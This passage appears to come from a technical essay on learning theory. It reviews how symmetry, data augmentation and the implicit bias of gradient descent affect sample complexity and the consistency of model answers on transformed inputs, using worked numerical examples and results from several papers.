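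The gap between the VC dimension and the orbit measures can be infinite. For example, if the inputs are the points of a circle and the class contains every labelling of them, the VC dimension is infinite. But the whole circle is a single orbit under the group of all rotations, so both orbit measures are 1.

### Three assumptions about the class

The number of examples also depends on whether the class contains a suitable function. Shao and colleagues distinguish three settings, and they call the inputs that the data distribution produces "natural". In their sign-flip example, the natural inputs are 1 and 2, both labeled 0, and a class with a single function can illustrate each setting.

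| Setting | What the class contains | Example of a class with one function |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | A function that is right on the natural inputs and on all their transformed copies | 0 everywhere |
| Relaxed realisable | A function that is right on the natural inputs, but perhaps not on the copies | 0 on positive numbers, 1 on negative numbers |
| Agnostic | Perhaps no function that is right on all the natural inputs | 1 on positive numbers, 0 on negative numbers |

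In all three settings, the true label is both certain and invariant. Shao and colleagues do not allow uncertain labels because it is unclear what invariance would then mean. In their example, a blurred image is equally likely to be a car or a tree, but the odds may change when the image is rotated. If cars appear upside down ten times as often as trees do, for instance, the upside-down version is probably a car. The coverage bound on consistency in the previous section assumes that the odds do not change.

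### A learner that does not know the symmetry

Even in the invariantly realisable setting, symmetry may not reduce the number of examples a learner needs if it has no information about the group. Shao and colleagues prove that for any class there is a group for which the VC dimension across orbits is at most 5, but any learner without information about the group, including plain ERM, needs a number of examples proportional to the ordinary VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$.

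The proof uses coin tosses to choose a hidden group. It starts with 800 inputs that the class shatters and sets one of them aside with the label 0. It then tosses a coin for each of the other 799, labeling the input 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The group consists of all the ways to shuffle the heads among themselves and the tails among themselves. Its orbits are the heads, the tails and the input set aside, plus at most two more for inputs outside the 800. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the construction gives the input set aside a probability of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 equally among the other 799.

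A learner that knows the group needs to see only one member of each orbit. If the coins have come out about evenly, 25 examples are enough for this with probability above 99%, and the learner then makes no errors. A learner that does not know the group can remember the labels it has seen, but it cannot use them to predict the other coins. After 25 examples, it has not seen about 97.5% of the 799 inputs and gets half of those wrong on average, for an overall error rate of about 39%. It would need about 2,080 examples to bring the expected error down to 5%.

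This comparison favours the learner that knows the group, because the orbits almost determine the labels. Rotations provide much less information about the labels. Suppose the 800 images are equally common and each of the 100 photographs has a random label, shared by its eight versions. A learner that can recognise rotated copies needs about 230 examples for an expected error of 5%, and one that cannot needs about 1,840, eight times as many.

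The proof also depends on fixing the learner before drawing the group at random, so that no learner can be well suited to all the possible groups. The theorem implies that the labels alone would not make a learner do well on whatever symmetry the task happens to have. A learner whose design happened to favour rotation-invariant functions would still do well if the group turned out to be rotations.

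### What augmentation gains and what it can lose

Data augmentation gives the learner some of this information. Shao and colleagues analyse it as ERM on a training set that contains every transformed copy of each training example. In the invariantly realisable setting, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension across orbits divided by $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. For the class of all labellings of the 800 images, the dimension that determines how many examples are needed falls from 800 to 100. One labelled example fixes the answers on its whole orbit, so a function that fits the augmented data can be wrong only on orbits with no training examples.

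Augmentation is still not always the best method, because it applies the symmetry to the training inputs but not to the new input. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and their negatives, and the symmetry is the sign flip. Each function in the class labels exactly 50 of the positive numbers 1 and everything else 0. The natural inputs are the 50 positive numbers that the true function labels 0. After a learner has seen 20 of them, any function in the class that fits these examples must place its 50 ones among the 80 unseen positive numbers, 30 of which are natural. On average, about 19 of the 30 get a wrong label. Augmentation adds the negatives of the 20 numbers, labeled 0, but this rules out no functions because every function in the class already labels all negative numbers 0.

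A learner that may return a function from outside the class can solve this problem without any data. Every function in the class labels −7 as 0, so any that is invariant on the orbit of 7 must also label 7 as 0. The same holds for every other natural input. The optimal algorithm of Shao and colleagues generalises this reasoning. For each new input, it considers only the labellings of the training inputs and the new input that come from functions invariant on the orbits of these inputs. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the VC dimension of orbits, which is 0 in this example, instead of the VC dimension across orbits, which is 50.

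In the relaxed realisable setting, augmentation can do worse than plain ERM. In one example, the natural photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. The class contains just two rules, "water background means water bird" and "water background means land bird". Plain ERM can identify the rule that is right on the natural photographs from a single labelled photograph. Augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background and the same label, so each rule is right on exactly one member of every pair. The two rules therefore have the same loss, and ERM on the augmented data cannot choose between them, however many photographs it gets. Even a learner that can output rules outside the class needs a number of examples proportional to the number of photographs if it cannot distinguish the originals from the copies.

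With that knowledge, a learner can check the rules on the originals alone. In the relaxed setting, the optimal number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension across orbits, and the algorithms that achieve it all distinguish originals from copies. The same measure applies in the agnostic setting, but the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, that means a factor of 400 instead of 20.

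Most of the results on augmentation require the transformations to form a group. The optimal algorithm for the invariantly realisable setting does not require this, so it also covers crops. Shao and colleagues leave open how to state a guarantee for augmentation with arbitrary transformations, which would be needed to cover paraphrases.

### Low error on natural inputs is not consistency

These theorems bound the error on natural inputs, so they do not guarantee consistency. In the bird example, plain ERM finds a rule with no errors on the natural photographs after one example. That rule changes its answer every time the background changes, so its answers disagree on every pair. Augmentation loses accuracy on natural photographs in this example. Neither method could have produced a consistent model, because the class does not contain one.

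If all natural photographs are upright, a learner can satisfy the PAC definition and still give arbitrary answers on rotated copies of new photographs. Augmentation prevents this for rotated copies of the training photographs, at least when the hypothesis class can fit them all. Even with augmentation, the guarantee for a new photograph covers only the upright version.

By the accuracy bound in the previous section, a model with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on natural inputs changes its answer on at most $(1+C)\varepsilon$ of the pairs, where $C$ is the coverage factor defined there. An error rate of $\eta/(1+C)$ is therefore enough to keep inconsistency at or below $\eta$. If 10% of the photographs are upside down, then $C=9$, and an error rate of 1% is enough to keep inconsistency at or below 10%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples required by the theory is ten times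 the number for a 10% error rate. As upside-down photographs become rarer, $C$ and the required number of examples grow without limit.

Richness alone does not make a model inconsistent either. The class containing the two background rules has a VC dimension of only 1, yet both rules are inconsistent on every photograph. The class of invariant labellings of the 800 images has a VC dimension of 100, and every labelling in it is consistent. Because this class allows every possible labelling of the 100 original photographs, a learner using it could still memorise random labels and be consistently wrong. Making a class smaller improves consistency only if it removes inconsistent functions.

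Restricting a class to its invariant functions reduces the number of examples needed. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, credit Abu-Mostafa with showing in 1993 that this lowers the VC dimension, though without estimating by how much. They measure the complexity of the inputs instead of the class. For $T$ transformations, their bound on the gap between training error and expected error can be up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller for an invariant classifier. Since the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, a classifier without the invariance could need up to $T$ times as many examples to reach the same bound. The full gain requires transformations that move images far apart. If a transformation barely changes an image, a classifier whose output varies slowly already gives nearly the same output for both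 versions, so building in the invariance gains nothing.

### How much invariance saves in kernel regression

VC theory bounds the worst case, whereas researchers can calculate the average error of kernel ridge regression quite precisely. This method predicts a number instead of a class and minimises squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions, so results about it do not transfer directly to cross-entropy. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs, measured by a kernel. Averaging the kernel over the group makes every prediction invariant.

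*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studies inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and an unknown function that stays the same under certain permutations of the coordinates. With enough data, a kernel with this invariance built in performs as well as an ordinary kernel with up to $|G|$ times as many examples, where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. The gain comes from having fewer functions to choose between. The ordinary kernel builds its predictions from waves of increasing frequency, and only about one in $|G|$ independent waves is invariant at high frequencies, though the share can be larger at low frequencies. A small training set is only enough to learn the low-frequency waves, so the full gain appears only as the number of examples grows.

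Increasing the effective number of examples can reduce error by a much smaller factor. If we know only that the unknown function does not change too steeply, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. An eightfold gain in effective examples then lowers the bound by 31% for $d=10$ and by 4% for $d=100$. Very large groups can lower it further. The group of all permutations of ten coordinates has about 3.6 million elements and would lower the bound by about 94%, though only with a very large training set. Bietti and colleagues found similar gains for sets of small deformations that do not form a group.

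Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the result from spheres to a wide range of curved spaces and to infinite groups. For a function of smoothness $s$, the error is in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M}/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and $d$ and $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M}/G)$ are the dimension and volume of the space of orbits. A finite group divides the volume by $|G|$, which has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by $|G|$. An infinite group can also lower the dimension. Rotations of a globe about its axis, for example, turn each circle of latitude into a single orbit, so a two-dimensional surface becomes a one-dimensional range of latitudes. For $s=2$, ten times as many examples then cut the error bound by a factor of 6.3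 instead of 4.6. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Another way to obtain an invariant function is to train as usual and then average the trained function's outputs over each orbit. Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and training returns $x^2+0.3x$. Averaging the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ removes the $0.3x$ term. If the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally common, the mean squared error falls from 0.225 to zero. Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, shows that when the true function is invariant, the error falls by exactly the average square of the part that averaging removes. For kernel ridge regression with noisy labels, Elesedy proves a lower bound on the expected improvement. This bound is positive unless the kernel already allows only invariant functions, and when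 the number of training examples $n$ is large, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

This lower bound shows that ordinary kernel ridge regression does not fully learn the symmetry from a finite set of noisy labels. If it did, averaging would have nothing to remove. This failure occurs even under favourable conditions, because Elesedy assumes that transformed inputs are as common as the originals ($C=1$ in the coverage bound). Bietti and colleagues also have full coverage, because their inputs are uniform on the sphere. With full coverage, an ordinary method can become consistent by becoming accurate, and invariance reduces the number of examples this takes. These results do not show how an ordinary method trained only on upright photographs would answer rotated ones.

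### Approximate, exact and unknown symmetries

Averaging over every member of a large group takes a lot of computation. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) compares how many transformed versions of a function must be averaged to make it exactly or approximately symmetric. If the class of functions is rich enough, exact symmetry requires all $|G|$ versions. Approximate symmetry only requires the average squared difference between the outputs at $x$ and $gx$ to shrink to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original size. On the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon$ versions are enough for that, and a random selection usually works. For a group of a million transformations and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 370 versions. For eight rotations it is 55, so averaging all eight is simpler.

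The paper also connects this saving in computation to the number of training examples. In linear regression, the error is proportional to the dimension of the function space divided by $n$. The space of all functions on the 800 images has 800 dimensions and its invariant part has 100, so exact averaging cuts the error by a factor of about eight. Approximate averaging cuts it by nearly as much, adding an error of order $\varepsilon$.

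However, only exact symmetry rules out contradictions on every input. With approximate symmetry, an average squared difference of 0.01 may mean that the outputs differ by 0.1 on every pair, which changes few labels if most outputs are far from the decision threshold. It may also mean that they differ by 1 on 1% of the pairs and agree on the rest.

Enforcing exact symmetry need not take much computation if it is done without averaging over all the transformations. A function unchanged by a 45-degree rotation is also unchanged by all eight rotations in multiples of 45 degrees, so one constraint replaces an average over eight versions. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, use this idea for regression. They draw transformations at random and keep each one that rules out a function the earlier ones allowed. Each transformation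 kept lowers the dimension of the remaining space by at least one, so in a space of $r$ dimensions they never need more than $r$ constraints, even for an infinite group. The method then finds the best function that satisfies the constraints. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of examples and the dimension of the data, and does not depend on the size of the group.

The same paper also covers the case where the symmetry is unknown. The learner knows a finite group $G$ and has to find which of its members leave the true function unchanged. These members form a smaller group $H$, such as the four quarter turns among the eight rotations. The algorithm draws members of $G$ at random and, for each one, fits the data with and without the constraint of invariance. It keeps the transformation if the constraint raises the error on held-out examples by no more than a small tolerance.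 If $H$ makes up a reasonable share of $G$, this finds $H$ with high probability in polynomial time. In a finite-dimensional space of functions, the error of the final estimate is within a constant factor of the best possible for a learner that knew $H$ from the start.

This does not contradict the theorem that a learner without knowledge of the group can need examples in proportion to the full VC dimension, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Shao and colleagues allow $2^{799}$ possible groups in the version with 800 inputs, and labels that give no information about unseen inputs. Soleymani and colleagues assume a known group that contains the right one, inputs that cover the whole space, and a true function drawn at random from the $H$-invariant ones, so that it is unlikely to have further symmetries. Their algorithm also tests for symmetry explicitly. They note that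 ERM and kernel ridge regression do not generally return invariant functions, even when the true function is invariant.

### Do worst-case bounds apply to trained networks?

One objection is that worst-case theorems describe neither real photographs nor the way people train networks. Elesedy makes a version of this objection to earlier work on invariance, including that of Sokolić and colleagues. Even if invariant models have a smaller error bound, modern training algorithms might favour invariant functions automatically, whatever the architecture, in which case building in the invariance would gain little.

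The objection is strong for the VC bounds. The small Inception network memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs, so its class presumably has a VC dimension of at least that order. Its error rate on the true labels was about 14%. To guarantee that rate, the VC bound would require roughly 50,000 / 0.14, or 350,000, examples, before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee did not apply to the network's training set. The network still did well because of factors that the VC dimension does not measure.

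The lower bounds are harder to dismiss because they hold for every algorithm, including gradient descent. They rule out a general guarantee, since no algorithm can exploit every possible symmetry without information about which one the task has. However, the hard group in the proof is artificial, so the bounds do not predict how gradient descent will behave on rotated photographs. If a trained network is consistent under rotation without enough coverage, something other than fitting the labels must explain it, such as the network's architecture or the implicit bias of its training.

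The kernel results address another part of the objection because they concern the typical error of a specific algorithm rather than the worst case. Ordinary kernel ridge regression does not favour invariant functions enough to make averaging redundant. Very wide networks can behave like kernel methods during training, and Elesedy expects the result to extend to them, but the proof covers only kernel ridge regression.

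## Which of the fitting functions does gradient descent choose?

Gradient descent tends to reach some fitting functions rather than others, which is called its implicit bias. This is the strongest objection to the existence proof, because if gradient descent reliably reached a consistent function, the billion inconsistent ones would not matter. But the bias favours consistent answers in some problems and contradictions in others, and changing how the inputs are encoded as numbers can be enough to switch a problem from one kind to the other.

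### How training on one input changes the answer to another

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ gives the label 1 a logit $f(x)$, and therefore a probability $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Each training label $y_i$ is 1 or 0. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss on one example with respect to its logit is $p(x_i)-y_i$, the predicted minus the true label. Gradient descent with very small steps on the summed loss therefore changes the weights at the rate

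$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

When the weights change, so does the logit at every other input $x'$. By the chain rule, its rate of change is $\nabla f(x')\cdot d\theta/dt$, which gives

$$\frac{df(x')}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x',x_i)\,\big(p(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x',x_i)=\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x_i).$$

If the kernel $K(x',x_i)$ is positive, training on $x_i$ with the label 1 raises the logit at $x'$. If it is negative, the logit falls, and if it is zero, the logit does not change. The correct label of $x'$ does not appear in the equation.

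An input $x$ and its transformed copy $gx$ always get the same answer if their logits start equal and $K(gx,x_i)=K(x,x_i)$ for every training example $x_i$, because the two logits then change at the same rate. The kernel is fixed for a model that is linear in its weights, but in a deep network it changes as the weights do, so the equality has to hold throughout training.

This condition is hard to meet when $x$ is a training example, because then $K(gx,x)$ must equal $K(x,x)$. If the gradients at $x$ and $gx$ have the same length, the two values are equal only when the gradients are the same vector, so no small change of the weights could separate the two answers. Agreement on the label is easier, since the two logits only need to have the same sign.

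### The same data in different units

In the two-weight example, the logit is $ac+bs$ for an animal $c$ and a background $s$, and the training set contains only $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The kernel, $cc'+ss'$, is zero between the flipped input $(1,-1)$ and either training example, so training never changes that input's logit. If the weights start at zero, the flipped input keeps a probability of exactly 0.5.

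Suppose instead that the background takes the values 2 and −2, which changes only the units and adds no information. The kernel between $(1,-2)$ and $(1,2)$ is now $1-4=-3$, while the kernel between $(1,2)$ and itself is 5. Whenever training raises the logit at $(1,2)$ by 5, it lowers the logit at the flipped input $(1,-2)$ by 3. Training from zero weights keeps the ratio $b=2a$, and the table shows the result when the logit for the right label has reached 6 on both training examples.

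| Size of animal | Size of background | a | b | Logit at the flipped input | Probability of the right label there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −3.6 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.973 |

All three rows have the same labels, loss and algorithm, so only the encoding determines whether the model's answers are consistent. In a photograph, the background often covers more pixels than the animal, which could have the same effect as a larger unit.

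### Cross-entropy prefers the largest margin

The example follows a general rule for linear classifiers. The margin of a weight vector is the smallest logit it gives to the right label of any training example, divided by the vector's length. Soudry and colleagues prove that if some weights classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin, from any starting point. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its logit grows. Late in training, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest logits, so the weights become a combination of those examples.

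Finding the largest margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1. When the background is twice as large as the animal, that vector is $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$, the same ratio as in the table. A larger feature needs less weight to produce the same logit, so maximizing the margin favors features that are large in the encoding, whether or not the label depends on them.

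The weights turn toward the best direction very slowly. The loss falls as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the distance from the best direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand, but the distance by a factor of only about two.

A model can therefore start out consistent and become inconsistent long after it has fitted the labels. With the larger background again, but starting from $a=5$ and $b=0$, the model initially ignores the background and gives both $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ a logit of 5. Training raises the first logit and lowers the second by three fifths as much, so the second reaches zero when the first is about 13.3. By then the training loss is below two millionths. Most people would have stopped training earlier, when the model still classified both inputs correctly.

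Soudry and colleagues note that this bias is specific to gradient descent, and that an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts its step sizes, has a different one. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, maximises the margin with length measured as the sum of the absolute weights. It would put all the weight on the background or the animal, whichever was larger. If the animal was larger, the model would be strictly invariant to the background. The theorem covers cross-entropy with more than two labels, but it extends to deep networks only when a single layer is trained, under further restrictions.

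*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that the preference for large margins leads models to rely on a shortcut, such as the background, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In the two-weight model, adding one training photograph with an unusual background would stop the model from relying on the background. The weights would then have to satisfy both $a+2b\ge1$ and $a-2b\ge1$, and the shortest vector that does so is $a=1$, $b=0$.

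Larger models can also fit that photograph by memorising a detail unique to it. Suppose there are ten training photographs, nine with the usual background and one with the unusual one. The animal has size 1 and the background size 2, as before, and each photograph also has a detail of size 3 that no other photograph has. The largest-margin solution gives the animal a weight of 0.347 and the background 0.213, and all ten photographs get a logit of 1 in favour of the right label. In the unusual photograph, the animal and background together contribute −0.08, and the detail contributes 1.08. A new photograph with the unusual background lacks that detail, so its logit is −0.08 and the model gets it wrong, even though the background was misleading in one of the ten training photographs.

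### A learner that cannot tell YY from YZ

Suppose someone tells you that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. You would probably conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) proves that many learning algorithms cannot make this generalization.

Let $L(D,w)$ be the rating that a model gives to the word $w$ after training on the data $D$, and let $\tau$ be a transformation of words. Applying $\tau$ to the data means transforming every word and keeping its label. The theorem has two conditions:

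- The data are unchanged by the transformation: $\tau(D)=D$.
- The algorithm treats transformed words like the originals: $L(\tau(D),\tau(w))=L(D,w)$.

It follows that the model gives $w$ and $\tau(w)$ the same rating, and the proof is one line:

$$L(D,\tau(w))=L(\tau(D),\tau(w))=L(D,w).$$

In the example, let $\tau$ swap Y and Z when they are the second letter and do nothing otherwise. No training word contains either letter, so $\tau$ leaves the data unchanged. If the algorithm treats all letters alike, the second condition holds too. YY and YZ then get the same rating, and at least one rating is wrong.

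The model is wrong to give YY and YZ the same answer, because the right answers differ. It is also inconsistent in the usual sense, since it gives different answers to words that should get the same one. Renaming the letters throughout a word preserves the right answer, and it can turn AA into YY and AG into YZ. A model that fits the training labels accepts AA and rejects AG. If it gives YY and YZ the same answer, its answer must change either between AA and YY or between AG and YZ.

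The training labels fit a list of good words as well as they fit the rule that the letters must match. Adding more words that lack Y and Z does not help, because the data still satisfy the first condition. A link between Y as a first letter and Y as a second letter would help, but it has to come from the encoding or the model. The theorem also applies when $\tau$ preserves the right answer, and then it guarantees agreement that we want.

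The second condition holds for a standard network trained by stochastic gradient descent if the transformation rotates or reflects the encoded words and leaves the distribution of the first layer's random starting weights unchanged. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy this requirement. The condition still holds if training penalizes the squared weights. Because the starting weights are random, the theorem implies only that the two ratings have the same distribution. A single network may rate YY above YZ, but at most half of all runs can accept YY and reject YZ.

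Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested three encodings. One-hot encoding represents each letter by 26 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The second encoding uses random vectors at right angles to one another. The third sets three random bits out of 26 to 1 for each letter. The theorem covers only the first two. The training set contained the 24 doubles from AA to XX and 48 words with two different letters. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on these words using cross-entropy, 40 times for each encoding. With the first two encodings, the ratings of new words containing Y and Z showed no pattern. With the third, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY on average, though far from perfectly. In this encoding letters share bits, so training on other letters also changes the answers for Y and Z. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*,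 had found the same pattern with the Adam optimizer.

They then replaced the letters with handwritten digits. One network turned each image into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a second network judged from two such lists whether the digits were the same. The second network, trained only on the digits 0 to 7, handled 8s and 9s better when the first had trained for one pass through its data than for twelve, although twelve passes gave the first network its lowest test loss. A good digit classifier puts nearly all its probability on one digit, so its output is close to a one-hot encoding, which makes the rule harder for the second network to learn.

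### Models that compare the letters

Brugiapaglia and colleagues also state the theorem for recurrent networks, which apply the same first-layer weights to both letters, but it cannot hold for them in general. For example, a network could use the shared weights to turn each letter into a random vector, then rate a word by the inner product of its two vectors. YY's rating would be the squared length of Y's vector, which is positive, while YZ's rating would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Training on words that contain neither Y nor Z would not change either vector. The recurrent networks in their experiments still failed with the one-hot encoding, so in practice sharing the weights is not enough unless the model also learns to compare the letters.

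Transformers compute such inner products in their attention layers. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, study tasks in which the label depends on how the symbols in a string relate and not on which symbols they are. They prove that ordinary fully connected networks fail on symbols that were absent from training, however much data they get. A sufficiently wide one-layer transformer succeeds if the data are numerous and varied enough. The proof trains only the last layer, with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The error is at most

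$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

with probability close to $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is large when no symbol is common. To halve the second term, the most common symbol has to become four times rarer.

The proof uses almost exactly the condition from the kernel equation. Two strings with the same pattern, such as CC and DD, may have a low kernel value with each other, but they have equal kernel values with most training strings, those containing neither C nor D, so training moves their answers together. CC and CD have different kernel values with those same training strings because attention depends on whether the two symbols match.

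The guarantee covers tasks whose answer is a number. When the answer is a symbol, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol absent from training. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes this by letting the input symbol pass through to the output. A similar change to the comparison step cut the data the transformers needed by about a factor of ten.

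### The fit of lowest degree

The functions that some models learn can be described more explicitly when the inputs are lists of ones and minus ones. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, and the degree of a product is the number of coordinates in it. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained models on every input outside some region and examined what they learned inside it. The models tended towards the minimum-degree fit, which puts as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree.

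For example, let the right answer be $x_0x_1$, and leave out every input with $x_0=x_1=-1$. The function $x_0+x_1-1$ gives the right answers on the other three combinations and has degree 1 instead of 2:

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Right answer | Minimum-degree fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Flipping both signs never changes the right answer, but it changes the model's answer at $(1,1)$ from 1 to −3. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$ changes neither answer. Abbe and colleagues show that the minimum-degree fit is always unique. So if an exchange or sign flip leaves the set of labelled training inputs unchanged, applying it to the minimum-degree fit gives another fit of the same degrees, which must be the same function. The fit therefore keeps the exchange symmetry, because the exchange maps the three training combinations onto themselves,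 but the argument doesn't cover the double sign flip, which maps $(1,1)$ onto the missing combination.

Abbe and colleagues prove the result for random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, trained under squared error. They assume that the number of coordinates $d$ is very large and that the right answer depends on only a few of them. Fitting a product of $k$ coordinates then requires squared weights in proportion to $d^k$, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. The result also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step in each hidden unit. It fails for squaring, because a product of two coordinates then requires no larger weights than a single coordinate, and it holds in a weaker form for the common hinge-shaped ReLU.

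In experiments with 15 coordinates, a transformer also came very close to the minimum-degree fit. In one task, the target was the sum of the products of all neighbouring triples around a circle, $x_0x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_{14}x_0x_1$, and the training data omitted inputs whose first three coordinates are all −1. Rotating the circle does not change this sum. For 14 of its 15 terms, the training data still included every combination of the term's three coordinates. The transformer learned those 14 terms but replaced $x_0x_1x_2$ with a lower-degree polynomial, which equals 7 instead of −1 on the omitted inputs. When the first three coordinates are −1 and the rest are 1, the correct answer is 9, but the minimum-degree fit gives 17. If that input is rotated by one place, the same fit gives 9. Other networks had a weaker form of the same bias.

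The rule is less reliable when the coordinates can take more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) gives an example in which the right answer is always 1. The first coordinate is 1 throughout training, and the others take at least three values each. The constant function 1 fits the training data and has degree 0, but a random features model with the activation $(1+x)^2$ learns $\tfrac{2}{5}x_1+\tfrac{3}{5}$, which is 1 in training and 0.2 when $x_1=-1$. Models with some other activation functions appeared to follow the rule, and transformers followed it on some tasks but not others.

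Pushkin and colleagues recover the rule either when the random weights are very small or when the inputs are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle instead of integers. As in the two-weight example, writing the same information differently can change which function the model learns.

### Recovering a whole orbit from a random part of it

Implicit bias can also produce the right symmetry. *Implicit Bias and Invariance* (Murray, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies Hopfield networks, which store patterns of zeros and ones. Such a network starts from a pattern and updates one unit at a time until nothing changes. It has memorised a pattern if these updates leave the pattern unchanged. Here each pattern describes a graph on $v$ vertices, with one unit for each possible edge. Renumbering a graph's vertices in every possible way produces its orbit.

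The training loss is a sum of exponentials rather than cross-entropy, but Soudry and colleagues' theorem also covers it, so gradient descent again approaches the largest-margin solution. Renumbering the vertices rearranges the network's weights without changing the length of the weight vector. The shortest vector that memorises the whole orbit is unique, so renumbering must leave it unchanged. For a graph on 20 vertices, this reduces 18,145 free parameters to three: one weight for pairs of edges that share a vertex, another for pairs that don't, and a common threshold.

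Murray and colleagues then prove that a random sample of the orbit is enough if every member is equally likely to be sampled. The solution for the sample is close to the solution for the whole orbit, and with high probability the network memorises every member. The number of examples needed does not depend directly on the size of the orbit. For cliques, graphs in which a fixed share of the $v$ vertices are all joined to one another, it grows at most as $v^4$. With 100 vertices and cliques of 50, the orbit has about $10^{29}$ members, while $v^4$ is $10^8$. With 20 vertices and cliques of ten, the bound has little practical value, because $v^4$ is 160,000 and the orbit has only 184,756 members.

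In experiments, the networks needed far fewer examples. The number needed to memorise half of a set of new cliques grew roughly in proportion to $v$, and for another family of graphs it grew roughly as $v^{2.2}$. These runs stopped after at most 1,000 iterations, although the theory may require exponentially many. However, a network can memorise an orbit without recognising it, because with one invariant choice of the three parameters it memorises every graph with the right number of edges, whether or not the graph belongs to the orbit.

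The two-weight model and the Hopfield network both approach the largest margin, but the two-weight model fails where the Hopfield network succeeds because their training data differ. Every renumbering of the graph was equally likely to appear in the Hopfield network's training data, while the flipped background could not appear in the two-weight model's. If the training set contained all four combinations of animal and background, the largest-margin solution would be $b=0$ at any scale, and the model would ignore the background.

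### Learning addition from part of the table

A model can get transformed inputs right without even coverage of an orbit. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) study addition modulo 61, in which sums wrap around as on a clock with 61 hours. They fit the training labels with a kernel, measure which combinations of input coordinates the fitted function is most sensitive to, adjust the kernel to emphasise those combinations, and repeat. This shows what happens when the kernel adapts to the data, although the method is not gradient descent on cross-entropy.

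After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs, the model answered all the others correctly. But when Tomàs and colleagues held out only the 61 doubles $(a,a)$, it got none of them right. Moving one more randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set raised the accuracy to 98%. Moving any number of pairs together with their mirror images, $(a,b)$ with $(b,a)$, did not help. With a different kernel, the accuracy recovered more gradually, and removing 200 random pairs brought it to 91%.

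Without doubles such as $(4,4)$, swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves the training set unchanged. The adapted kernel reflected only this symmetry, which can turn $(3,5)$ into $(5,3)$ but cannot connect any training pair to $(4,4)$. Getting from $(3,5)$ to $(4,4)$ takes another symmetry of addition, adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other. The model correctly treated $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ alike, but that was not enough to find the sums it had not seen.

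The model also had to get either all the doubles right or all of them wrong. Adding the same number $k$ to both inputs maps the training set onto itself and adds $2k$ to every label. Nothing in the model distinguishes one number from another, so the argument of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, extended to shifted labels, implies that its error on $(a,a)$ is the same for every $a$.

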